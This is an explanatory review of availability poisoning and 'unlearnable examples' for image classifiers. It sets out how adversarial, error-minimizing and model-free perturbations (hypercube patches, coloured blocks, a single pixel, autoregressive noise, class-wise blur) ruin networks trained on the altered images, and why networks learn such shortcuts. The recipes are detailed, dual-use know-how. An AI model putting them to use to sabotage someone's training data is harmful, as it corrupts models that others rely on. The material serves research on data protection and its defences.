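The trained network classified 99.99% of its own training images correctly with the perturbations but only 6.16% without them. The photographs are the same in both cases, so the network must be relying on the perturbations. Ordinary overfitting, in which a network memorizes particular photographs, would not produce this result.

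Relabelling gives more direct evidence about what the perturbations contain. Fowl and colleagues left the poisoned images unchanged but replaced their correct labels with the surrogate's predictions, so a dog perturbed towards cat was now labelled "cat". A network trained on the relabelled images reached 75.69% accuracy on clean test images when the labels were the surrogate's full lists of class probabilities, and 78.98% when they were only its top class. If the perturbations had merely hidden or destroyed information, wrong labels should not have helped.

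These figures are much higher than the 43.7% that Ilyas and colleagues obtained with a fixed permutation, perhaps partly because they come from a larger perturbation budget. According to Tao and colleagues, that line of work usually limits perturbations to an L2 size of 0.5, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1. An L∞ budget of 8/255 allows an L2 size of up to 1.74 on a CIFAR-10 image, more than three times as much.

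The surrogate's labels could pass on what it had learned from clean data, so Fowl and colleagues ran a control for the relabelling test. They used the surrogate to label SVHN's photographs of house numbers and trained a new network on those instead. The network reached only 30.19% accuracy on CIFAR-10. This is above the 10% expected by chance, so the labels may carry some information, but they cannot account for most of the recovery.

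Adversarially trained surrogates provide another check. Adversarial training perturbs images afresh at every step, which makes a network rely less on fragile features. When Fowl and colleagues used a surrogate trained this way, its perturbations made a weak poison, and the new network still reached 81.79% accuracy. An attack on a model that makes little use of fragile features would probably add few of them.

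### Raising and lowering the loss on the same surrogate

Tao and colleagues used the same kind of trained surrogate to make two sets of perturbations for CIFAR-10, one that raised the surrogate's confidence in an assigned wrong class and one that raised its confidence in the correct class. With a budget of 8/255, a ResNet-18 trained on images with the first set reached 15.70% accuracy on clean images, and one trained on images with the second set reached 61.35%. Ordinary training gave 94.62%.

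Tao and colleagues' simple model supports this. Shifting the fragile features towards the correct class raises their average from η·y to 3η·y, so the best classifier for the altered data relies on them too much. They prove that this always does some harm on clean data, but less than shifting the features in the opposite direction. With the numbers used above, accuracy falls only from 97.7% to 97.1%, because the fragile features still point to the correct class.

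Yet error-minimizing noise, which also favours the correct class, reduced accuracy to about 20%. The difference is probably due to the surrogate model. Huang and colleagues computed their noise on a surrogate that had not yet learned to recognize the objects, whereas Tao and colleagues used a fully trained one, whose loss was already so low that the noise could reduce it only slightly.

Error-minimizing noise therefore succeeds by giving the network a new cue for the correct class, while adversarial noise succeeds by attaching one class's existing cues to another class. Tao and colleagues' simple model describes only the second effect well, because its ideal classifier always uses the robust feature. A neural network may barely learn to recognize the object if the noise predicts the label well enough.

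Which class the noise favours matters less when every image in a class carries the same pattern, because that pattern identifies the label either way. In Tao and colleagues' tests, class-wise noise lowered accuracy to 9.40% when it favoured a wrong class and to 13.58% when it favoured the correct one.

However, networks seem to learn adversarial patterns from fewer images than other noise requires. Huang and colleagues tested this by adding the class-wise noise of a wrong class to clean test images. Adversarial noise misled the network more than 75% of the time even when only 20% of the training images had carried it, while random or error-minimizing noise needed 80%. Huang and colleagues suggest that adversarial examples are hard to fit, so the network has to learn more from the noise on them. Large gradients therefore don't protect the network and may make it learn the false association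 faster.

### How strong should the attack be?

Fowl and colleagues succeeded in using adversarial examples as poisons, which seems to conflict with Huang and colleagues' finding that sample-wise adversarial noise was ineffective. Both groups attacked a pretrained network with the same limit on perturbation size. The clearest difference is that Huang and colleagues used 20 gradient steps, while Fowl and colleagues used 250.

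The number of attack steps matters. In Fowl and colleagues' tests, clean accuracy fell from 16.53% after 50 steps to 9.87% after 100 and 6.25% after 250. Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Poisons that are learned faster are more effective*, found that a ten-step attack left accuracy at 61.84%. The target may matter too. Huang and colleagues describe noise that maximizes the model's error but mention no fixed wrong class for each label, and Fowl and colleagues found the untargeted form unstable. Later research supports Fowl and colleagues on the main point. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of methods that keep models from learning or retaining data, conclude that error-maximizing noise usually works better in sample-wise form.

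Extra steps may help by making the perturbations work on networks other than the surrogate. A perturbation can exploit a peculiarity of one network's weights without adding any feature that another network would recognize. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs". Ilyas and colleagues had earlier acknowledged this possibility, citing perturbations that Preetum Nakkiran designed not to transfer between networks. A new network could not learn a good classifier from those perturbations, so an adversarial example is not always a useful poison.

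Sandoval-Segura and colleagues tested whether transfer between networks predicts how strong a poison is. They trained four different networks on clean CIFAR-10 and measured how many of the perturbed images each one misclassified, then trained a new ResNet-18 on each poison. Some of their attacks used momentum, which makes each step continue partly in the direction of earlier steps. Others changed colours by applying one function to the whole image, and the most complex also shifted pixels slightly and added ordinary noise.

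| Attack | Perturbed images misclassified by other networks (average) | Clean accuracy after training on the poison |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 17.34% | 61.84% |
| 100 steps | 80.26% | 11.59% |
| 250 steps | 91.70% | 8.15% |
| 10 steps with momentum | 33.63% | 25.27% |
| 100 steps with momentum | 41.46% | 14.58% |
| 250 steps with momentum | 38.12% | 12.36% |
| 100 steps, recolouring | 59.64% | 86.93% |
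| 100 steps, recolouring, pixel shifts and noise | 91.13% | 80.00% |

The most elaborate attack transferred about as well as the 250-step attack, but the network trained on its images still reached 80.00% accuracy. Bugs specific to one surrogate cannot explain this, because the images also misled the other networks. Recolouring and shifting pixels may mainly disrupt the features of the correct class without consistently adding those of another, but the experiment did not test this. The comparison is also uneven because the recolouring attacks were not limited to the 8/255 budget.

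The 250-step attack with momentum misled other networks less than half as often as the ordinary 100-step attack, yet the two poisons did almost equal damage. This further weakens the evidence for a link between how often an attack misleads other networks and how much damage it does as a poison.

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues conclude that stronger or more transferable attacks do not reliably make stronger poisons. Their figures support this for transfer, but less clearly for the number of steps. More steps lowered the final accuracy with both ordinary and momentum attacks, although going from 100 to 250 made little difference. The ordinary attacks also used different surrogates, a ResNet-50 for 10 and 100 steps and a ResNet-18 for 250, so the extra steps may not account for all of the improvement. The conclusion about steps is based on the highest accuracy a network reaches at any point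 in training, and by that measure the 250-step poison was weaker than the 100-step one.

*Self-Ensemble Protection* (2022) made these poisons more effective by attacking several checkpoints, which are copies of one surrogate's weights saved at different points in its training. The checkpoints' gradients differ considerably, so together they act like separate surrogates but require only the computation needed to train one. With an added loss term based on the checkpoints' internal features, the method lowered the trained model's average accuracy to 17.47%, compared with 45.10% for the best earlier results.

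## Can a shortcut be made without training a model?

The optimized poisons need a surrogate model or a kernel, and they take from about half an hour to several days to compute. Yet class-wise random noise also ruined a ResNet-18 without any optimization. Yu and colleagues noticed that a linear classifier could sort the perturbations from each of four optimized methods by class. To test whether this property was enough to ruin a model, they wrote a short program that makes such perturbations from random numbers.

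### Points around the corners of a hypercube

A hypercube is the equivalent of a cube in more than three dimensions. The program gives each class one corner, scatters points around it, and turns each point into a faint pattern of blocks. For one colour channel of CIFAR-10, it works as follows:

1. Pick an unused corner for the class. In 25 dimensions a hypercube has about 34 million corners, so there are enough for any dataset.
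2. For each image in the class, draw 25 random numbers from a normal distribution and mix them using a random matrix that the whole class shares. This gives each class a differently shaped cloud of points.
3. Add the coordinates of the corner.
4. Arrange the 25 numbers in a 5 by 5 grid, enlarge each one into a patch of 8 by 8 equal values, and crop the result to 32 by 32.
5. Scale the pattern down and add it to the image.

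A version with 4 by 4 pixel images and 2 by 2 patches is small enough to work out by hand. Each point then has four coordinates. This version leaves out the mixing in step 2.

```
corner for cats        (+1.0, +1.0, −1.0, −1.0)
random scatter         (+0.2, −0.1, +0.3, +0.1)
point for one cat      (+1.2, +0.9, −0.7, −0.9)

pattern       1.2   1.2   0.9   0.9
              1.2   1.2   0.9   0.9
             −0.7  −0.7  −0.9  −0.9
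             −0.7  −0.7  −0.9  −0.9
```

Each image has its own pattern, but the patterns of one class stay close to that class's corner. If the corner for ships is (+1, −1, +1, −1), subtracting the third number in a pattern from the second gives about +2 for cats and about −2 for ships. A linear classifier can do this subtraction directly on the pixels.

Yu and colleagues scaled the patterns to an L2 size of about 1.30 on CIFAR-10, or a typical change of 6/255 per colour value. A ResNet-18 trained on the altered images reached 13.54% accuracy on clean ones, lower than with error-minimizing noise but higher than with the strongest adversarial poison. The patterns also worked on a ResNet-50 (14.9%) and a DenseNet-121 (10.6%), but less well on a VGG-11 (28.3%). Making them took less than three seconds without a graphics processor (GPU), while error-minimizing noise and adversarial examples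 each took about an hour with a GPU.

The poisoning depends on the patches. When Yu and colleagues drew a separate number for every pixel instead, the trained networks remained accurate on clean images. Most training routines crop and flip each image at random, so a pattern rarely appears twice in exactly the same place. Without patches, shifting the image by one pixel puts an unrelated number at every position, and a rule that relies on exact positions fails. With 8 by 8 patches, a sideways shift of two pixels leaves three quarters of the values unchanged. A flip only mirrors the coarse grid, which gives the network one more coarse pattern per class to learn. Yu and colleagues suggest that patches help because they make neighbouring values similar, as in natural images.

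The program doesn't use the images as input, so an owner needs no data beyond their own pictures. Yu and colleagues tested this on WebFace, a collection of photographs of 10,575 people, by altering the training pictures of 50 of them. The trained network recognized those 50 people in 13.6% of their clean test pictures, compared with more than 80% for everyone else. Error-minimizing noise had lowered recognition to about 16% in the same kind of test, but Huang and colleagues had needed pictures of 100 other people to compute it.

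### Random noise and coloured blocks

An even simpler method adds the same random blocks of colour to every image in a class. For each class, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues divide the image into equal regions and choose at random whether to raise or lower each region's red, green and blue values by 8/255. With 1,024 regions, each region of a CIFAR-10 image is a single pixel, and the pattern is ordinary class-wise random noise.

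| Regions | Clean accuracy at the end of training | Highest clean accuracy during training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.79% | 75.83% |
| 2 | 31.14% | 34.96% |
| 4 | 11.45% | 24.51% |
| 16 | 20.32% | 24.54% |
| 64 | 13.00% | 33.21% |
| 128 | 12.22% | 44.26% |
| 1,024 | 11.64% | 66.58% |

A single region does little harm, perhaps partly because it allows fewer patterns than there are classes. Three two-way choices give only eight tints, so at least two of the ten classes must share a tint. Four regions allow 4,096 patterns.

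Coarse blocks take effect sooner than fine noise. With 1,024 regions, the network was fairly accurate before it collapsed, but with four regions its accuracy never rose above 24.51%. This was the lowest peak among the 25 poisons compared, including error-minimizing and adversarial ones. Coarseness alone is not enough, though, because Sandoval-Segura and colleagues also made smooth class-wise patterns from a few low frequencies, and these left final accuracy between 29% and 49%.

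Fine random noise is also unreliable across networks, as Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues found in *Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning* (2022). They limited every poison to an L2 size of 1, a little over half of what the 8/255 budget allows. Class-wise random noise then reduced a DenseNet to 9.96% accuracy, but a VGG-19 still reached 81.98% and an EfficientNet 86.89%. With patterns of 16 blocks, all seven networks they tested scored between 12.97% and 25.49%. When they halved the limit to 0.5, random noise did not harm a ResNet-18.

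### One pixel per class

A block can be as small as a single pixel. In *One-Pixel Shortcut*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022) choose one position and one colour for each class, and set the pixel at that position to that colour in every image of the class. For example, every cat image might have a white pixel near the top left corner, and every ship image a blue one near the bottom.

They consider only extreme colours, in which red, green and blue are each either 0 or at the maximum. This gives eight colours at each of 1,024 positions, or 8,192 candidates per class. For each candidate they measure how much the pixel would have to change in every image of the class, then compute a score:

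```
D      =  |red − target red| + |green − target green| + |blue − target blue|

score  =  mean of D over the class  /  variance of D over the class
```

A high score means that the change is large in most images and about the same size in all of them. Suppose a class has four images, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1, and the pixels we are considering are all shades of grey.

| Candidate | Grey level in the four images | D | Mean | Variance | Score |
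|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corner pixel, set to white | 0.2, 0.3, 0.2, 0.3 | 2.4, 2.1, 2.4, 2.1 | 2.25 | 0.0225 | 100 |
| Corner pixel, set to black | 0.2, 0.3, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.6, 0.9, 0.6, 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.0225 | 33.3 |
| Centre pixel, set to white | 0, 0, 0, 0.6 | 3, 3, 3, 1.2 | 2.55 | 0.6075 | 4.2 |

The white corner pixel gets the highest score. The centre pixel would change more on average, but it is already fairly light in one image, so the planted colour would stand out less there. The score is calculated only from images of the class itself, so it does not reflect whether images of other classes happen to have the same colour in that place.

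The search took about 30 seconds for CIFAR-10, while generating error-minimizing noise took about half an hour. Wu and colleagues then trained six networks on each poison. Two of the networks, CVT and CCT, are compact vision transformers, which compare parts of an image with each other instead of relying mainly on small sliding filters.

| Network | One pixel | Error-minimizing noise | Unaltered images |
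|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 11.45% | 23.72% | 94.10% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 12.76% | 23.96% | 96.08% |
| ResNet-18 | 15.56% | 19.58% | 94.01% |
| CCT-7-3×1 | 17.95% | 27.06% | 88.98% |
| CVT-7-4 | 18.21% | 27.60% | 87.46% |
| LeNet-5 | 22.19% | 26.98% | 70.27% |

The single pixel did more damage than the optimized noise on every network. The difference was smallest on the ResNet-18, the surrogate used to optimize the noise, so part of the pixel's advantage may come from not depending on a surrogate. Accuracy showed no clear trend with network size, staying between 14.74% and 21.75% across six versions of WideResNet with between 0.37 million and 146 million weights. On the first 100 classes of ImageNet, where a pixel is a far smaller part of the picture, a ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 76.18% to 9.68%.

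These networks appear to classify by the pixel. When Wu and colleagues move one class's pixel to an image of another class, the networks often still predict the pixel's original class. Changing three pixels per class instead of one lowered the ResNet-18's accuracy to 9.74%, but the extra pixels are easier to see.

### Noise in which each pixel depends on its neighbours

A trainer can estimate a class-wise pattern by averaging all the images of a class, which blurs the objects together but leaves the shared pattern. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues therefore looked for noise that differs in every image but still follows a rule specific to the class. They used an autoregressive process, in which each new value is a weighted sum of earlier ones, with fixed weights.

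In two dimensions, the process works in a window of 3 by 3 pixels. Eight of the nine values are already known, and the rule computes the one at the bottom right:

```
new value  =  β₁·v₁ + β₂·v₂ + … + β₈·v₈
```

Each class has its own eight coefficients β for each colour channel. To make a perturbation for one CIFAR-10 image, the program fills the first two rows and columns of a 36 by 36 grid with random numbers. It then slides the window from left to right and top to bottom until the grid is full. It discards the first four rows and columns, which include the random start, and scales the rest to an L2 norm of 1. Each image gets a different random start, so images of the same class get different perturbations.

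The result looks like irregular texture, but a small convolutional filter can recognize it. Such a filter multiplies the values in a window by fixed weights and adds them up. If the weights are the eight coefficients followed by −1, the filter computes the value that the rule predicts and subtracts the actual value. For noise made by that rule, the answer is zero in every window. A one-dimensional version with two coefficients shows this:

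```
class A    next = ½ · last + ½ · last but one       4   8   6   7   6.5
class B    next = last but one                      4   8   4   8   4

filter A   (½, ½, −1)      on A:   0   0   0        on B:   2  −2   2
filter B   (1, 0, −1)      on A:  −2   1  −0.5      on B:   0   0   0
```

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues built a three-layer network out of such filters and set all its weights by hand instead of training it. The first layer applies one filter per class and replaces negative outputs with zero. The second keeps the largest output from each filter, and the third subtracts that number from 1. In the example, noise from class B scores 1 with filter B and −1 with filter A. The full version classified 5,000 perturbations from each of ten processes without error.

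This test used the noise alone, but a trainer's network receives the noise added to a photograph. Two properties of the rule help it remain detectable there. First, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues make its coefficients add up to 1, so the filter's weights add up to 0. The filter's output for an altered image is its output for the photograph plus its output for the noise, so areas where the photograph is uniform add nothing. Second, the rule holds in every window regardless of scale or position, so making the noise fainter or cropping the image does not break it.

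Finding suitable coefficients is the slow part. The program draws eight random numbers, scales them to add up to 1, and rejects them if the resulting noise grows without limit. It also rejects them if the filters already chosen respond too weakly to the new noise, since the two classes would then be hard to tell apart. The search took about 11 hours for ten classes on one ordinary processor. It only has to be done once, and the same coefficients were used for CIFAR-10, SVHN and STL-10, which has larger photographs. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues published their coefficients, so another poisoner could skip the search, but a trainer could also use them to build matching filters.

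A ResNet-18 trained on this poison reached 11.75% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images, 6.77% on SVHN, 11.65% on STL-10 and 4.24% on CIFAR-100. Five other convolutional networks scored between 9.24% and 15.17% on CIFAR-10. A vision transformer scored only 19.66%, although the noise was designed for networks that use convolution. Error-minimizing and adversarial noise of the same L2 size both left the transformer at about 41%. At half the L2 size, the autoregressive noise still kept the ResNet-18 to 14.28%.

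The L∞ budget suits this noise less well because a few of the noise values are much larger than the rest. Clipping them at 8/255 would break the rule, so the poisoner has to scale down the whole pattern until the largest value fits. Accuracy with the scaled-down noise was 20.49%.

### A different blur for each class

All the recipes so far add or replace colour values. Sadasivan, Soltanolkotabi and Feizi (2023), in *CUDA*, instead give each class a slightly different blur, using a separate filter of 3 by 3 numbers for each. One of the nine numbers, chosen at random, is 1, and the other eight are random numbers between 0 and 0.3. The filter replaces every pixel with a weighted sum of the pixels around it, and the program then divides the image by its largest value to bring it back into the normal range. The eight smaller weights add up to 1.2 on average, so together they count for slightly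 more than the single weight of 1.

The size of the change depends on the picture. Take a row of stripes with the values 0, 100, 0, 100, and two one-dimensional filters:

```
filter (0.3, 1, 0.3)      0  100  0  100    →    60  100  60  100
filter (0.1, 1, 0.1)      0  100  0  100    →    20  100  20  100
```

The first filter reduces the contrast of the stripes from 100 to 40, and the second reduces it from 100 to 80. If the stripes had half the contrast, each filter would change them half as much, whereas added noise has the same size on any image. Any image is a sum of coarse and fine waves, and a blur multiplies the strength of each wave by a fixed factor. The network can therefore identify the class by how much fine detail remains relative to coarse detail.

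A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 images blurred with a different filter for each class reached 18.48% accuracy on clean images. When Sadasivan and colleagues blurred every class with the same filter, accuracy was 90.47%, so loss of detail cannot explain the result. The network was evidently classifying images by their blur, because its accuracy on blurred test images was 99.91% when each class had its usual filter and 2.53% when the classes exchanged filters.

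Sadasivan and colleagues support this with a proof for two classes of normally distributed data. For any blur applied to one class, there is a blur for the other that makes the best classifier for the blurred data less accurate on clean data than the best classifier for clean data. The theorem guarantees only that some accuracy is lost. The size of the drop on real images comes from experiments.

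Blurring CIFAR-10 took 10.8 seconds, and the ImageNet subset took about nine minutes, compared with about four hours for error-minimizing noise. Li, Wang and colleagues later repeated the CIFAR-10 test in *Detecting and Corrupting Convolution-based Unlearnable Examples* and got a somewhat weaker result, with the ResNet-18 reaching 26.49% accuracy.

### Cost, visibility and what the poisoner must know

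The table compares the five recipes on CIFAR-10. The last column gives a ResNet-18's clean accuracy after ordinary training.

| Recipe | Computation | L2 size of the change | What a viewer might notice | What the poisoner needs besides labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypercube patches | Under 3 seconds | 1.30 | Faint blocks | Image size | 13.54% |
| Four coloured regions | A few random choices per class | 1.74 | Faint tinted blocks | Image size | 11.45% |
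| One pixel | About 30 seconds | Up to 1.73 | A bright or dark dot | The images of each class | 15.56% |
| Autoregressive noise | About 11 hours, once | 1.00 | A faint checkered texture | A set of coefficients | 11.75% |
| Class-wise blur | 10.8 seconds | No limit | Blur and dark edges | A secret random seed | 18.48% |

The accuracies come from separate experiments with different training routines, so small differences between them mean little. The times also depend on the equipment. Sadasivan and colleagues report half an hour for adversarial poisons, while Sandoval-Segura and colleagues report about six hours on four GPUs. Most of the simple recipes take far less than half an hour.

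A perturbation's budget doesn't reliably indicate how visible the change is. Turning one pixel from black to white has almost the same L2 size as changing all 3,072 colour values by 8/255, but it looks different and exceeds an L∞ limit of 8/255 by a factor of about 32. The blur has no numerical limit. Sadasivan and colleagues chose its strength by eye, because stronger blurs did more damage but were easier to see. Li and colleagues point out that the borders of the blurred images tend towards black, probably because pixels there have fewer neighbours to add up.

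Secrecy matters most for the blur, because anyone who has both a clean image and its blurred version can work out the filter for that class. Sadasivan and colleagues therefore assume that the owner deletes the originals. Even without the originals, Kim and Sandoval-Segura (2024), in *Learning from Convolution-based Unlearnable Datasets*, recovered some of the lost accuracy by sharpening and filtering the blurred images.

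None of the five recipes requires knowledge of the trainer's network, but all of them require the labels. Everyone who alters images of one class also has to use the same corner, pattern, pixel, coefficients or filter. This is easy for a company that releases a whole dataset, and manageable for someone who wants to protect their own face, because the class consists of that person's photographs. Strangers who each post a few pictures of their cats would have to coordinate.

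*A Survey on Unlearnable Data* (2025) describes a trade-off in which methods without a surrogate apply more widely but sometimes do less damage. In ordinary training on CIFAR-10, the difference in damage appears small. In their original tests, all five recipes reduced clean test accuracy to at least slightly below the 19.93% reported for sample-wise error-minimizing noise, though none matched the 6.25% of the strongest adversarial poison.

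### Later recipes

Later work has mostly varied the blur or applied the idea to other kinds of data. Li and colleagues made two new versions to check that their countermeasure worked on more than one kind of blur. One blurs only along rows and the other only along columns, with a different strength for each class. *Dual-branch Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2026) cites a method that applies a class-wise transformation to three-dimensional point clouds, and Hapuarachchi and Xiong cite PosCUDA, which uses convolution to poison audio. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* still uses a surrogate model but reduces it to a linear classifier.

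## Why does a network learn the planted pattern instead of the object?

Faint blocks, a single bright pixel and a slight blur look nothing alike, but each can ruin a ResNet-18. In every case the poisoner has marked the images of a class with something that a network can detect more easily than the object. The usual explanation of the damage has five steps:

1. The planted pattern predicts the label of every training image.
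2. The pattern is simpler than the object, meaning that a simpler rule can turn it into a label.
3. Gradient descent therefore fits the pattern first.
4. Once the network uses the pattern, the loss falls, and little gradient is left to teach it semantic features, the ones that show the object itself.
5. Ordinary images lack the pattern, so the network no longer has the cue it relies on.

The poisoner ensures the first step by altering every image. Researchers have measured the second step on real poisons, and experiments support the fifth. Versions of the third and fourth have been proved, but only for networks much simpler than a ResNet-18. The explanation fits error-minimizing noise and poisons made without a model better than it fits adversarial poisons, which also do harm by tying features of one class to another.

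### A two-feature example

Suppose a classifier separates cats (y = +1) from ships (y = −1) using two numbers per image. The first measures a planted pattern and equals 3y in every training image. The second measures the object's shape and equals y. The classifier multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results to get a score.

```
margin                     m  =  y · score
loss                       ln(1 + e^(−m))
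probability of wrong label q  =  1 / (1 + e^m)

push on the pattern weight    3 · q
push on the shape weight      1 · q
```

Both pushes contain the factor q. When the weights are zero, the margin is zero and q is 0.5. When the margin reaches 4, with nine tenths of it from the pattern, q has fallen to 0.018, so each image changes the shape weight about 1/28 as much as at the start.

The table shows training in very small steps, where time is the number of steps multiplied by the step size. The last column is for a second classifier trained on the same images without the pattern.

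| Time | Margin with pattern | q with pattern | Shape weight with pattern | Shape weight without pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.18 | 0.102 | 0.22 | 0.44 |
| 5.8 | 4.01 | 0.018 | 0.40 | 1.64 |
| 100 | 6.90 | 0.001 | 0.69 | 4.57 |

The shape is equally informative in both runs, but with the pattern present its weight ends up less than a sixth as large.

Even so, the first classifier would label clean images correctly, because a cat without the pattern gets a low but positive score of 0.69. Slower learning alone therefore doesn't explain a fall to 10% or 20% accuracy. Real networks start with random weights on many other features, which also affect the score. If these features added random amounts with a standard deviation of 1, the first classifier would be right on about 75% of clean images and the second on almost all of them. A real network also has to build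 its measurement of shape from pixels over several layers, and every layer needs gradient to learn.

The theory in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) indicates that a shortcut bias is inevitable in a network with one hidden layer of ReLUs (units that replace negative values with zero), but not in a linear model.

### Why an invisible pattern is a strong signal

Changing all 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an L2 length of about 1.74, almost the same as turning one pixel from black to white (1.73). A person notices the pixel but misses the other change, because it is tiny at any one point compared with the picture around it. A classifier can detect that change by adding up the evidence from all points.

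To see how much this helps, take a pattern that raises or lowers each value by 8/255 at random. Give a filter the weight +1/√3,072 wherever the pattern raises a value and −1/√3,072 wherever it lowers one. The filter's response to the pattern is:

```
3,072 × (8/255) × (1/√3,072)  =  1.74
```

Suppose each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1, varies between photographs with a standard deviation of 0.25. Because the filter's signs are random, most of this variation cancels out, and the filter's response to the photographs typically also has a standard deviation of about 0.25. The pattern shifts each colour value by only an eighth of a standard deviation, but it shifts the filter's response by about seven standard deviations. The filters in a convolutional network cover only a few pixels, but later layers can combine their responses across the image.

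A planted pattern works as a shortcut only if it helps the network tell the classes apart. Random noise drawn separately for each image can be just as large as a planted pattern, but it does little harm because no filter responds to it differently for cats and ships.

### How simple are real perturbations?

Yu and colleagues measured this for four earlier methods. They separated the CIFAR-10 perturbations from their images, gave each perturbation the label of its image, and trained two simple classifiers on them. The table shows how many training examples each classifier fitted.

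| Training data | Linear classifier | Two-layer network |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 49.9% | 70.1% |
| DeepConfuse perturbations | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| NTGA perturbations | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Error-minimizing noise | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Adversarial, untargeted | 91.5% | 99.9% |
| Adversarial, class-targeted | 100.0% | 100.0% |

These accuracies were measured on the training examples, so they don't show that the same rule would work on new perturbations. But the perturbations were still easier to fit than the clean images, only half of which the same linear classifier could fit.

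Yu and colleagues also tested whether the perturbations were linearly separable because of the surrogate models used to make them. Those models used ReLUs, which make a network's output piecewise linear and might have favoured perturbations that a linear classifier can separate. When Yu and colleagues replaced the ReLUs with a smooth function, a linear classifier still fitted between 92.7% and 100% of the new error-minimizing and adversarial perturbations. Linear separability is therefore common among these poisons, though some later poisons work without it.

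### The preference for simple features

A network could in principle use both the pattern and the object. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) tested whether networks do this, using data in which several features each predict the label. The paper measured a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as well as possible with that feature alone. The boundary needs one piece if the feature puts one class on the left and the other on the right, and two if it puts one class in the middle and the other on both sides.

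Their theorem covers a dataset with one feature of each kind, both perfectly predictive, and d − 2 inputs of pure noise. They prove that a network with one hidden layer, trained by mini-batch gradient descent, soon relies almost entirely on the one-piece feature. Its weights on that feature are roughly √d times larger than its weights on the two-piece feature, ignoring logarithmic terms. This holds even when the gap between the classes is much narrower along the one-piece feature, which makes the resulting boundary less safe.

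Shah and colleagues then stacked handwritten digits on top of CIFAR-10 photographs, always pairing zeros with cars and ones with trucks. Four standard networks, including a ResNet-50, learned to classify these images perfectly. Randomly swapping the photographs had no effect on their outputs, while swapping the digits made their predictions no better than chance. Yet a network trained on the photographs alone reached 95.4% accuracy. A fully poisoned dataset similarly offers an easy cue alongside the object, but the poisoner hides that cue inside the photograph.

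A network can learn an easy cue even when a harder one is more reliable. In another synthetic dataset, the simple feature allowed at most 95% accuracy, while each of the complex features allowed 100%. Fully connected networks still used only the simple feature and misclassified about 5% of test examples. When a planted pattern matches every training label, learning the object would do even less to reduce training error.

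Shah and colleagues conjecture that their findings apply more widely. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that such demonstrations used partly artificial datasets because the field had no general, rigorous definition of a feature. The digit and the photograph in a stacked image are easy to tell apart, but it is much less clear what counts as one feature in an ordinary photograph, or how simple that feature is.

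### Which feature comes first?

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, prove the most complete version of the third and fourth steps. Each example is a list of d numbers, all +1 or −1. The label depends on whether the first two numbers have the same sign. The third number equals the label except in a small share λ of examples, and the remaining numbers are noise. They train both layers of a two-layer ReLU network with ordinary mini-batch SGD.

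The third number represents the planted pattern, and the first two represent the object. The third predicts the label on its own, so the first few updates already push the network towards using it. Neither of the first two gives any information about the label by itself, so they help the network only when it combines them. Similarly, a single pixel is very little help in recognizing a cat.

The proof divides training into phases:

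- In a very short opening phase, the signs of the weights on the third number line up so that every neuron uses it to support the correct label.
- The weights on the third number then grow exponentially. Those on the first two numbers also grow, but their initial push is smaller by a factor of about √d, so they fall far behind.
- For most of the remaining time, the margin is large and the loss small. The third number's weights grow more slowly, and the growth of the other two is multiplied by a factor that shrinks exponentially with the margin, much like q in the two-feature example.

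By the end of training, accuracy is close to 100% on examples where the third number matches the label and close to 0% where it has the opposite sign. Without the third number, the network would have learned the correct rule from about the same amount of data. The theorem requires λ to shrink towards zero as d grows. A fully poisoned training set is the extreme case, because it has no exceptions. The theorem does not cover test images without the pattern, because the third number is always +1 or −1.

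Exceptions matter because they keep the loss from vanishing. When LaBonte and Muthukumar simulated larger values of λ, the network eventually learned the correct rule as well. Some of its neurons used that rule, while others kept using the shortcut. For an idealized single neuron, they derive how long the correct rule takes to overtake the shortcut:

```
time  =  ln( √g / w₀ ) / ( 2λ(1 − λ)·g )        with  g = ln( (1 − λ) / λ )
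```

Here w₀ is the neuron's initial weight on the correct rule. If w₀ is 0.01, the formula gives about 13 units of time when 10% of the examples contradict the shortcut, 59 when 1% do, and 404 when 0.1% do.

Other recent theory also supports the claim that shortcuts have an early advantage. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves it using the neural tangent kernel (NTK), the approximation that NTGA uses in place of the training run. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that a shortcut becomes easier to learn as its correlation with the label rises. In a poisoned training set, that correlation is as high as possible.

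What happens later in training is less clear. In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) trained a network on coloured digits. It learned the colour quickly and only later came to rely mainly on the digit's shape. They argue that training on the whole dataset at each step favours the shortcut, while training on small random batches favours the intended feature. Their proof assumes that the network already contains separate parts for the shortcut and the intended feature. Networks in the poisoning experiments are also trained on small batches, but they still rely on the shortcut. Random batches probably help less when the planted pattern predicts the label of every image.

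### How one feature starves another

Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for the fourth step in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*. They consider a class in which every image contains one feature and only some images contain a second. Neither feature occurs in the other class, so either one is enough to identify the class. Suppose training stops when the network is 99.99% confident about images with only the common feature. Under strong simplifying assumptions, they prove that if a tenth of the images contain the second feature, the network is at most 72% confident about an image with only that feature, where 50% is chance. If one image in a hundred contains it, the limit is 52%.

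A planted pattern is in every image of its class, whereas a cat's whiskers or ears are visible in only some. The pattern is therefore more frequent than these features, as well as simpler.

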